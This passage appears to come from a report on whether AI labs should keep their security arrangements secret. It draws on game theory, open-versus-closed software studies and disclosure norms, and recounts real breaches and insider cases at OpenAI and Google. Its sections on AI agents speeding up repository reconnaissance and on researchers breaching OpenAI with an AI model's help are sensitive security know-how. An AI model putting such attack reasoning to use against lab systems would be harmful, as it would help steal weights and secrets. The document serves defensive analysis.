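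The grid describes the system at one moment. Swire added a dynamic part to the model because owners who expect scrutiny have a reason to improve their systems. If a lab's weakness stays in the Military case for years, the lab may be right each day not to disclose it and still end up less secure than if someone had forced it to fix the weakness.

### Two games with opposite results

Economists and computer scientists have used game theory to study whether hiding a defence makes sense when both sides act rationally. Pavlovic (2011) argued in *Gaming security by obscurity* that it can. Game theorists distinguish between a player's type, or how the player tends to behave, and the player's secrets, such as the cards in a poker hand. In cryptography, the algorithm is the type and the key is the secret. Shannon's assumption that the enemy knows the system therefore describes a game in which types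 are public and only secrets are hidden. Pavlovic asked what happens when types are hidden as well, which he thought was closer to real security. He considered the usual assumption one-sided because it lets attackers query the system as much as they like but never lets the system query them.

His example is a game between an attacker and a defender whose territories have borders of equal length and who have equal forces to spread along them. The defender must keep enough land to store an asset. Each player can see the other's next move anywhere on a straight line between two points he controls. A defender who draws his land into a tight circle protects the largest area, but an attacker who surrounds the circle sees all of it and pushes wherever it is weakest. The defender sees nothing until his border moves, so he loses. A better defender lets the attacker advance a little, which brings the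 attacker's forces into view, and then herds the attacker to where the defender can watch and block every move. This defender wins in the long run.

The result assumes that the two sides have equal forces, that the defender has land to spare, and that the attacker cares only about land and so takes every bait. Pavlovic calls the model crude and admits that real attackers are harder to bait. A patient state attacker who suspects a decoy will leave it alone. Even if the model is right, it mainly supports hiding decoys and monitoring, because the defender wins by seeing more than the attacker. It does not support a lab that hides its barriers but does no monitoring.

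Pavlovic also suggested a kind of obscurity that would remain even if a system's code were published. He assumed that attackers can obtain the code, since reverse engineering usually works, and argued that they still have to devise an attack from it. To measure this difficulty, he proposed finding the shortest programs that turn the system's code into the attack's code and taking the running time of the fastest one. If that time is very long for every possible attack, the system is safe even though everyone can read its code. He left much of the formal work for later, and nobody can calculate the figure for a real network. The proposal depends on attackers having limited skill at reasoning and programming.

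Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Honest hackers report what they find, while malicious ones exploit it and usually gain more from it. Only closed systems cost anything to search, and this cost drives away hackers who expect a small reward, most of whom are honest. As a result, a malicious hacker is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

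The proof requires enough hackers that few systems go unsearched, which is not a demanding condition. If many hackers each have the same small, independent chance of picking a given system, and five are expected to pick it, the chance that none does is under 1%. The proof also requires that at least some honest hackers can search open systems at no cost. This condition fits popular software, which people can examine at home, much better than it fits a lab's network. Park and Park count a system as open partly because its owner promises not to sue researchers or pays them for reports. A lab that publishes a network diagram but forbids testing does not meet that part of the definition.

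Their model also assumes that searching a given system is equally hard for honest and malicious hackers. Alarms make it harder for malicious hackers, because testers invited by the lab don't mind being noticed. A lab can therefore hide its layout from strangers and still show it to testers it pays, which avoids most of the harm that Park and Park describe. If it hides the layout from everyone, their result applies fully.

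### When secrecy replaces the work

Obscurity does the most damage when people inside the organisation treat it as a reason to skip other security work. For example, a team may leave a server out of a penetration test because nobody outside knows it exists. Secrecy adds protection only if the server's defences are already good enough without it. An auditor can look for this problem by comparing the systems that testers examined with the systems that can reach the model weights.

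Unfixed flaws are the second sign. Park and Park quote a 2004 text saying that software companies denied bugs existed, and did not bother to fix them, until outsiders began routinely publishing them. They add that newer research suggests the habit is still not uncommon. In a lab, the habit would show up in the list of known weaknesses, as entries that stay open past their repair date with a note that an attacker is unlikely to find them. Such a note may be correct when written and become wrong later. Pavlovic observes of DVD copy protection that obscurity sometimes stops protecting a system, when reverse engineering improves or a defender's attention lapses. Each disc carried its own decryption key, hidden, but the encryption was so weak that any computer fast enough to play the disc could find the key in 18 seconds by trying every possibility. Researchers had published that method before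 the well-known program for copying discs appeared, but it had seemed too obscure for everyday use.

The third sign is secrecy about facts that would not help an attacker. A lab that will not say whether an outside firm tested its defences last year can hardly claim that the answer would speed up a break-in. Embarrassment or commercial interest is a more likely explanation. In a later article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire separated the security motive for secrecy from the competitive motive of keeping an advantage over rivals. Both can be legitimate, but only the first supports a claim that disclosure would be dangerous. Swire's 2001 draft also predicted that companies with market power and government agencies that face no competition would hide more than is good for society. Labs that give "security" as their only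 reason for withholding something should be able to say which attacker disclosure would help and roughly how much work it would save.

### What AI agents change

In November 2026 Reuters reported, in an article that NDTV republished, that OpenAI had kept most of its code in a single repository. According to five people familiar with the company's practices, anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The article suggests that the repository's size and complexity may have deterred some intruders in the past, and that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, can now search that much material. It names no intruder who was deterred, so this effect is plausible but unproven.

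OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not hold all of its code or the critical details of its models, including the weights. If that is accurate, the company relies on access controls for its most valuable material and has lost only a secondary layer of protection. However, the security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers got into the main repository in July 2026 with help from an Anthropic model, and OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings. Three of Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, and that staff often modified these tools but did not always test the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now conducts regular reviews.

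Searching a hidden network creates activity that defenders can detect, but reading code that has already been copied does not, so a repository's complexity can only slow an intruder down. If a skilled engineer needed 2,000 hours, about a working year, to understand a complicated repository, 100 equally skilled AI agents that divided the work evenly would need 20 hours. The 2,000 hours and 100 agents are invented figures, and agents may divide the work badly or misread what they find, but even a tenth of that speed-up would remove most of the deterrent. The same applies to old documentation, chat archives and anything else that was safe mainly because nobody had time to read it. Pavlovic's proposal has the same weakness because it relies on attackers finding it hard to derive an attack from a system they can read.

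Obscurity that forces attackers to probe live systems holds up better. Suppose agents make better guesses and need only 15 probes instead of the 40 in the first example. At a 2% chance of detection per probe, the attacker's chance of staying undetected rises from 45% to about 74%. Defenders can also use agents to read logs that nobody had time to read. If that raises detection to 5% per probe, the attacker's chance falls back to 46%. It is unclear whether defenders will keep pace, but they have no similar remedy for a copied repository, because a lab cannot detect someone reading files on another computer.

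## What open and closed software shows about disclosure

No experiment has compared AI labs that publish their defences with labs that keep them secret. The closest evidence comes from software, where some programs have public source code (the text that programmers write) and others do not. Researchers have compared the two for more than twenty years. Advocates of openness often quote the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", while opponents reply that attackers can read the code too.

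### Why openness might help both sides equally

In the 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson argued that openness helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, and that under standard assumptions the two effects cancel. He defined open and closed systems only by how hard it is to find a flaw in them, so his argument is not limited to source code.

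Anderson's argument starts from a result about ordinary bugs. Each bug has a rate Eᵢ, the chance that one random test triggers it, so the chance that it is still undiscovered after t tests is e^(−Eᵢt). Testers find the frequent bugs early and the rare ones much later. In a large program with many bugs of very different rates, the chance that the next test triggers any of them settles at about K/t, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. The average time to the next failure therefore grows in proportion to the time already spent testing. Long before anyone explained this, engineers had noticed that a system that must run for 100,000 hours between failures needs at least 100,000 hours of testing. Anderson treated security flaws as bugs of this kind, and an attacker as one more tester.

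Suppose the owner closes the system, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If earlier testers had full access, the attacker's chance of success per attempt drops to K/(λt). But if those testers also worked without the source code, their testing was equivalent to only t/λ with the code. The attacker's chance is then K/(λ × t/λ), which is K/t again. The closed system has more flaws left, but each is harder to find, and the two effects cancel.

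Anderson also considered the usual commercial case, in which employees test with the source code and outsiders then test without it. Tens of thousands of outside testers soon outweigh a few dozen employees, even if λ is as high as 100. A lab's internal network doesn't have that many outside testers. The table applies the formula to commercial software and to a lab's network, using invented hours, with K set to 1 and λ set to 4.

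| System | Staff testing, full access | Honest outside testing | Average hours an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open product | 1,000 hours | 40,000 hours | 41,000 |
| Closed product | 1,000 hours | 40,000 hours, each worth a quarter | 44,000 |
| Lab network, design published | 1,000 hours | None, since outsiders may not test it | 1,000 |
| Lab network, design secret | 1,000 hours | None | 4,000 |
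| Lab network, design secret, staff test less | 200 hours | None | 800 |

Opening or closing the product makes little difference, as Anderson said. For the network, secrecy gives the lab the full factor-of-4 advantage, because publishing the design helps attackers and brings in no honest testers. The last row shows how a lab can lose this advantage. If secrecy leads its staff to do less than a quarter of the testing they would otherwise do, the lab ends up worse off than if it had published.

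### What breaks the symmetry

The result holds in what Anderson called a perfect world, where flaws are numerous and independent, testers find them at random, and the owner fixes each one immediately. A longer version of the paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (2005), lists the ways real systems differ from this ideal.

Vendors and customers don't fix flaws at once. According to an engineer's study that Anderson cites, IBM used to repair bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time somebody reported them. Customers also put off installing fixes, sometimes sensibly, since an update can break a critical system. When Anderson was writing, most network attacks used flaws that were already public and had a fix.

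Finding one flaw can also lead people to others. The processors that banks use to protect cash machine PINs had existed for some 20 years, but few people outside the payment industry had ever examined their obscure design. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The earlier lack of published attacks was evidence only that few people had looked. A lab with no known break-ins through an internal system is in a similar position if nobody skilled has tried.

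The quality of testing matters too. Anderson thought that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than people who want to break the system. For example, after Sky TV scrambled the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the scrambling.

Testing alone can't protect a large system against a patient attacker, whether the system is open or closed. If a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average, an attacker who needs only one of them will succeed after about 1,000 hours. A defender who has spent a million hours looking has only about a 0.1% chance of having found that particular flaw. This is a reason to have several independent layers of defense.

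### Whether finding flaws uses them up

All of this assumes that finding and fixing flaws makes a system better. Eric Rescorla questioned that in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). From the available data, he could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for long periods, which would mean that years of repairs had barely reduced the number left. Anderson pointed out that patched software would then be almost as easy to attack as before, while unpatched machines would become trivial targets, so publishing flaws could do more harm than good.

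In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter set out to answer Rescorla with better data. They studied OpenBSD, an open operating system whose developers had long put security first and whose every change is on public record. They traced each of the 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 back to the release that introduced it. Of these, 87 (62%) were already present in the first version they studied, mostly because 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first.

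Half of the 87 old flaws that people found took at least 2.6 years to come to light, which is a long time for a project with careful developers and public code. But discovery did slow, from 58 old flaws reported in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Under the statistical model that best fitted the data, the estimated rate fell from about one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. Under the same model, people had found about two thirds of the old flaws, which would leave roughly 40 still unknown after seven and a half years.

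Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how many people were looking for flaws, or how skilled they were, so some of the decline may reflect lost interest. A longer follow-up makes it less likely that lost interest explains all of it. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues studied 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of the Firefox browser. They concluded that both become more secure with age, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. Rescorla's doubt looks too strong for well-maintained software, but the improvement is slow.

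*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) directly compares open and closed software. It covers 17 widely used products, eight open and nine closed, matched by type: browsers, email programs, web servers, office software, operating systems and databases. Schryen took the flaws from the US government's vulnerability database and checked by hand whether the vendor had fixed each one.

| Measure | Open products | Closed products |
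|---|---|---|
| Typical severity of flaws, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of flaws that were highly severe | 30% | 46% |
| Share of published flaws with no fix | 17.6% | 30.4% |

The open products look better on every measure, but the two severity differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.06). The closed products also varied enormously in the share of flaws left unfixed. Microsoft had left 4% of the flaws in its 2003 office suite unfixed and 66% of those in Internet Explorer 7. Schryen concluded that the vendor's own policy mattered more than whether the code was open. That seems right, although a comparison of 17 products could easily miss a moderate advantage for either side. The comparison also leaves out every flaw that a vendor found and never published, and closed vendors have more opportunity to withhold flaws.

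### Heartbleed and XZ

Two famous flaws in open software show what "enough eyeballs" means in practice.

Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that a large share of the world's websites relied on. It could expose passwords and even a server's private keys. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and nobody reported the problem for two years. Neel Mehta of Google found it around the start of April 2014, and engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently within days while improving one of their testing tools. The public heard on 7 April. Anyone could have read the code during those two years, but the project had only one full-time developer, and the companies that depended on it mostly assumed that somebody else was checking.

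Rescorla's argument assumes that a second person is very unlikely to find the same flaw, which would make keeping quiet about it fairly safe. The double discovery of Heartbleed is evidence against that assumption. This is only one case, but Schryen notes that Ozment had also found evidence of rediscovery in OpenBSD. A lab that knows of a weakness in its own systems should not assume that no one else does.

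XZ Utils is a small compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. In February 2024 a release went out with a backdoor that could have given its author access to a great many servers. Whoever planted it had spent more than two years earning a trusted position in the project. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should and investigated until he found the cause. He told the Linux distributors first, then published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux. He did not report it to the project itself because somebody there appeared to be involved.

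Openness helped Freund, who could trace an odd delay through other people's code without asking permission. It also helped the attacker, because the project accepted work from strangers. Freund started looking because of the delay, and a backdoor that caused no delay might have reached ordinary servers. Reviewers had not caught this one by reading the code, and part of it was not in the public repository where they would have looked.

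Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier for the point that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws those people find. Both cases illustrate this condition. Publishing code lets people study it, but they also need a reason to do so.

### From secrecy to deadlines

Whether to publish a system is a different question from whether to publish a flaw in it, and the security field has changed its position on publishing flaws more than once.

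In the 1980s, people who found a flaw usually told the vendor or a few trusted colleagues. The CERT Coordination Center, founded at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 after a worm spread across the early internet, took reports in private, passed them to vendors and published advisories. Many researchers came to think that vendors did nothing about flaws while they were kept secret. In the 1990s they began posting flaws in full to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, a practice known as full disclosure. Full disclosure pressured vendors, but it also informed attackers at the same time as users, before any fix existed.

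Suppressing publication worked badly too. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting flaws in cash machine systems that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. Anderson says they published their technical report just before the hearing because of the threatened order, and people downloaded it more than 110,000 times.

Coordinated disclosure came out of this as a compromise, with deadlines that apply whether or not the vendor has acted. In 2000 the CERT center set a default of 45 days. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's products and other companies', has used 90 days since 2014. In 2025 it also began announcing the affected product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details. Anderson wrote in 2002 that without the threat of eventual disclosure "little may get done". He also recognized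 that deadlines have limits, citing a vendor that used up a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame.

Some evidence supports both halves of the compromise. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from the CERT center and SecurityFocus, a security website, and estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open source vendors were faster to patch than closed ones, and all vendors were slower with flaws that the CERT center had not handled, which suggests that a competent go-between also helps.

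Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted the flaws from 2001 to 2003 in the researchers' data and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. A raw plot can mislead, though. Arora and colleagues found that vendors patch severe flaws faster, so if finders tended to report the worst ones privately, private reporting would look faster than it is. The 29-day estimate depends on how well the researchers corrected for such differences, and it describes the vendors of twenty years ago.

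The case for telling the vendor first rests on what attackers do after publication. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Symantec researchers Bilge and Dumitras studied zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that nobody has yet made public. They used records of which files had appeared on 11 million computers and when, from customers who had agreed to share them, to find malicious files that were circulating before the flaws they exploited became public. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before disclosure. Afterwards, the volume of attacks on the same flaws rose by as much as 100,000 times.

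Each side can cite this study. Leaving the flaws unpublished did not prevent attacks, since attackers had already been using them for most of a year. But publication spread the attacks from a few selected victims to anyone who had not updated. The study can't measure how many unpublished flaws attackers are using, and a state attacker's best ones would be among them. The huge multiplier also starts from a very small number, so it is better evidence of how many people attack than of how much damage they do.

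### AI systems that look for flaws

Until recently, a shortage of skilled people limited how much code anyone read. AI systems now do much of this work on both open and closed code.

Most of the public evidence concerns open code. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted in open source programs and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. It would therefore have been in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and for about twenty years afterwards.

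Closed systems are also vulnerable to automated and AI-assisted attacks. In June 2025 an automated tester built by the start-up XBOW reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. It worked as an outsider would, mostly on companies' live websites. The three researchers who got into OpenAI's code repository in July 2026 with the help of an Anthropic model were also attacking a closed system.

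These results don't show that either open or closed software is inherently more secure. Researchers test open programs more because the source is available, so finding more flaws in them is only weak evidence that they contain more. In Anderson's terms, AI lowers λ, because tools that can work from a finished program or a live website have less need of the source code. As λ approaches 1, closing a system protects it less. The owner of closed code still has one advantage that the maintainers of an open project lack, because it can run the best tools on the full source before anyone else can.

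What happens after a flaw is found may matter more. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open source project curl, credited AI tools with finding dozens of real bugs in 2025, but ended the project's bounty payments in January 2026 because of a flood of worthless AI-written reports. If AI finds flaws much faster than people can check and repair them, attackers gain the advantage, because they need only one that works. A large company with paid engineers can keep up better than a volunteer project if it assigns them to this work.

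### What carries over to a lab

The evidence applies differently to the software a lab shares with everyone else and to its other systems. Much of a lab's software is shared, including Linux, web browsers and encryption libraries. The lab has to install fixes for this software like any other downstream user, so it faces the jump in risk that the Symantec figures show on the day a flaw becomes public. A lab also gains from reporting the flaws it finds in shared software, because other users' reports protect it in return.

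A lab's own security arrangements, by contrast, have no outside contributors to do the honest testing that keeps Anderson's equation balanced. They also have no downstream users who could install a fix, so the most customers could do about an announced weakness is withdraw their data. An unfixed weakness in a lab's own network therefore belongs in Swire's Military case.

Once a lab has fixed a weakness, though, publishing it is safer for the lab than it would be for a software company. Bilge and Dumitras saw attacks multiply after disclosure because many machines were still unpatched. A lab has only its own systems to repair, so it can fix them all before publishing. It also has to check for the same mistake elsewhere in the company, because related flaws tend to occur together, as the banks learned with their PIN processors.

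The finding that transfers best to AI labs is that vendors repaired flaws sooner when they expected the public to find out. Schryen's figures show how much some vendors left unrepaired when the choice was theirs. No outside group like Project Zero sets a date for publishing a lab's internal list of weaknesses. The lab can create similar pressure without telling attackers anything, for example by agreeing that any serious weakness still open after 90 days goes to the board or to an outside auditor. Nobody has measured whether a private deadline works as well as a public one, and Anderson's nine-month story suggests that a deadline without consequences doesn't.

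Coordinated disclosure also assumes that the owner can fix the problem in the time allowed. Hall and colleagues mention a comparison between AI and biosecurity, where the norms for discussing flaws are stricter because the flaws are hard to repair. Parts of a lab's security are also hard to repair. Changing a network's architecture takes months, and a patch cannot recover stolen weights.

Hall and colleagues' lessons for AI mostly concern the models rather than how companies guard them. They want AI developers to adopt clear procedures for receiving reports of flaws and to protect the researchers who make them, as the security field learned to do after years of legal threats. They admit that much of the field's experience survives as folklore, with few written records, so their case rests more on history than on measurement. One of their recommendations does apply directly to a lab's security.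 They argue that developers should describe what a system does not protect against fully enough that a reader who thinks of a new threat can tell whether it is covered. A lab can do that for its defences as a whole by naming the attackers it does not expect to stop, without describing any of its controls.

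## Whether secrecy hides more from the public than from state attackers

Keeping a network layout or a list of weaknesses secret protects a lab only from attackers who do not already have this information. Most criminals probably do not have it, but state attackers may. Some critics therefore conclude that secrecy keeps the public ignorant without much hindering the attackers who matter most.

### The argument and its weak step

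The argument has four steps.

1. States can recruit insiders and break into internal systems.
2. Labs have let many of their staff see sensitive information.
3. A capable state may therefore already know much of what a lab withholds from the public.
4. The public has no such routes, so secrecy mainly shields the lab from criticism.

The best-known example of the first step in the technology industry is from Twitter. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two of its former employees with spying for Saudi Arabia. According to RTV Slovenija's *ZDA nekdanja zaposlena pri Twitterju obtožujejo vohunjenja za Savdsko Arabijo*, Twitter caught one of them looking at private account data in late 2015, after he had obtained data from more than 6,000 accounts, and he left the country that December. Prosecutors claimed that an aide to the Saudi crown prince recruited the other with an expensive watch and that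 the Saudis paid him $300,000, according to BusinessLIVE's *US trial begins of former Twitter staffer said to be a spy* (2022).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. He thought that only dozens of people at a lab needed the details of any one breakthrough. According to a Reuters investigation that NDTV republished in November 2026, machine learning grew out of universities, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept some of that open culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas.

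The evidence for the third step is much weaker. Aschenbrenner quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that all American AI labs were "fully penetrated" and that China received their research and code every night. Andreessen gave no evidence for this in the quoted passage.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the third step, that a state may already know the information, to the claim that secrecy mainly hides it from the public. That claim holds only if the state has actually obtained the information and other attackers have no use for it.

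### Brundage's argument about who pays

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, makes a related point in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that does not depend on what states know. He observes that security slows a company down, while a breach the public never discovers harms users and national security but does no direct damage to the company's finances or reputation.

Secrecy can reduce what a lab spends on security, as some invented figures show. Suppose a break-in would cost a lab $5 million to clean up, plus $45 million in lost business if the public heard of it, and would cost other people $100 million. A $6 million security measure would cut the chance of a break-in by 20 percentage points. A lab that expects publicity would save $10 million on average (20% of $50 million), so it buys the measure. A lab that expects to keep the break-in quiet would save only $1 million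 (20% of $5 million), so it does not buy the measure, although doing so would spare other people $20 million on average.

In the Twitter case, much of the harm fell on people outside the company. BusinessLIVE reports that US and human rights organisations blame the stolen data for the imprisonment and torture of critics of the Saudi government.

Brundage uses the point to explain why companies spend too little on security, and he does not conclude that they should publish their defences. He also notes that a major incident that ruins a company's reputation would slow it down later, so companies still have some incentive to invest in security. But the argument applies to criminals as well as states, and it holds even if no foreign intelligence service has ever broken into a lab.

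### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The public learned of the breach in July 2024 from a New York Times article that relies on two anonymous people familiar with the incident. The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

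OpenAI executives told employees about the breach at an all-staff meeting in April 2023, and also told the board. They decided not to announce it publicly because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the company did not inform the FBI either, and that nobody appears to have thought the intruder had links to a foreign government.

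The reported reason for silence did not include any claim that an announcement would have helped attackers. A company can fairly ask whether its customers needed a warning, but the loss of research details also matters to people who are not its customers.

In 2023, while still at OpenAI, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to the Reuters investigation. In it he warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, and he shared it with some board members after the intrusion. GZERO Media reports that employees worried that if a private individual could get in, foreign adversaries such as China could too. That is a reasonable inference about what China could do, but it is not evidence that China broke in.

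OpenAI told Reuters that the intruder reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. This limits the harm, but it also supports the claim about openness, because Reuters says the intruder came away with details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A state with one recruit anywhere in the company could have read the same channels.

### The conviction of a Google engineer

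According to trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large AI models. During the same period, he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese company and founding another.

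The FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Software engineer charged in AI tech theft* (2024), and the Attorney General announced the charges on 6 March. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft would do so.

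Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage verdict in August, ruling that the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network.

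The courts have found, subject to the appeal, that an insider took a large amount of AI infrastructure secrets from Google over about a year. They have not found that he meant to help a state when he took them, and the verdict does not establish whether any Chinese agency received the files. Older accounts that call this a proven case of espionage are out of date.

The case also suggests how much theft can go unnoticed. *Situational Awareness* describes Google as probably the best protected of the labs, and argues that Ding drew attention only because he began promoting start-ups in China so openly. If Aschenbrenner's reading of the indictment is right, an equally capable thief who kept quiet might never have been prosecuted.

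### The recording device at OpenAI

OpenAI staff found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room on about 30 September 2026. Federal agents arrested an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and the public learned of it four days later, when prosecutors unsealed their complaint. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives these dates and says that people in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

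OpenAI published its own account on the same day. It said it had referred the matter to the FBI and dismissed the engineer, and that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) quotes the statement.

Prosecutors later alleged, in a filing of 23 November, that Alfozan's computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September, many involving possible trade secrets. They also said that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing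 the Financial Times, reports that at least one recording was of a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family urged Alfozan to join an AI initiative in the kingdom.

None of this has been proven. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an over-curious tinkerer. The indictment of 27 October covers only the interception of oral communications, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) points out. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, though days later one of them told the court that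 investigators had found trade secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse granted bail, remarking there was no "spy story" before him, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors then asked to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported on 3 December that a judge would hear the request that day.

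The later filings do not contradict OpenAI's statement, because recordings of meetings are not weights, code or customer data. But a member of the public who read that list in October could easily have concluded that nothing important was at risk. When a lab lists what an intruder did not take, readers should ask what kinds of information the list leaves out.

### Years of staff warnings

The five people who described OpenAI's shared code repository to Reuters also said that some employees had raised security concerns with top executives and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Those employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

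OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. It cited its recent actions and the chief information security officer who joined in October 2024. One source said that a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. That was before the article appeared, so OpenAI was not merely reacting to it. But the company published a blog post about its "next internal security sprint" after Reuters asked for comment.

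These are anonymous recollections of warnings, and some of the sources may have grievances or incomplete knowledge. They are good evidence that employees saw security weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that anyone exploited them.

### How long the public waited

| Event | When insiders or police knew | When the public learned | Delay | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system | April 2023 at the latest | July 2024 | About 15 months | Two people spoke anonymously to a newspaper |
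| Theft of Google's AI secrets | January 2024 at the latest | March 2024 | About two months | Prosecutors announced charges |
| Recording device at OpenAI | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 days | Prosecutors unsealed a complaint and OpenAI issued a statement |
| Warnings by OpenAI staff | Before late 2022 | Partly in 2024, more fully in November 2026 | Up to four years | Current or former insiders spoke to journalists |

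The public learned of these events within weeks when police brought a case, but only after more than a year when they did not. Four events at two companies are too few to establish a rule, and they exclude anything still secret. But they support Brundage's worry, because in the two slow cases the public relied on people willing to talk without permission.

The four cases offer much less support for the claim that states already know. No court in any of them has found that a government obtained a lab's secrets.

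### Why a state may know less than critics assume

Intelligence services have limited staff and money, and each operation risks exposure. On RAND's scale, only a handful of operations get top priority, and those have to cover every target a government cares about, from armies to chip makers. Brundage cites a reported cost of around a billion dollars for Stuxnet, the sabotage of an Iranian nuclear facility. Even Aschenbrenner concedes that China probably does not yet grasp the importance of advanced AI well enough to make its most extreme efforts.

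*Situational Awareness* also contains an example of secrecy working against a state. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons, found that it might serve in a reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. A German physicist made the same measurement in 1941 and got it wrong. With no published result to check against, the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner, drawing on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, says this choice doomed the project. Secrecy worked even though Germany had excellent physicists and strong reasons to want the figure. But Fermi's result was a single fact known to a few people, which made it far easier to protect than a company's messages.

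How much a state is likely to know depends on the kind of information. Brundage, like RAND, considers algorithmic secrets much harder to protect than weights, and he would concentrate on protecting the weights. He notes that the private keys behind secure websites, some worth billions to a thief, routinely stay safe. A lab can therefore reasonably assume that a determined state knows its main research ideas, without assuming that the state also has its weights, alarm rules and current list of flaws.

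States also do not share all their stolen information with one another. If China has a lab's network layout, North Korea and Iran may not, and publishing the layout would give it to both.

### The attackers who are not states

Criminals, opportunists and curious individuals who attack companies vastly outnumber state attackers, and RAND's first three levels mainly concern them. The 2023 intruder was apparently not working for a state. No one has reported state involvement in the 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic by researchers from Hacktron AI and Cathedral Systems.

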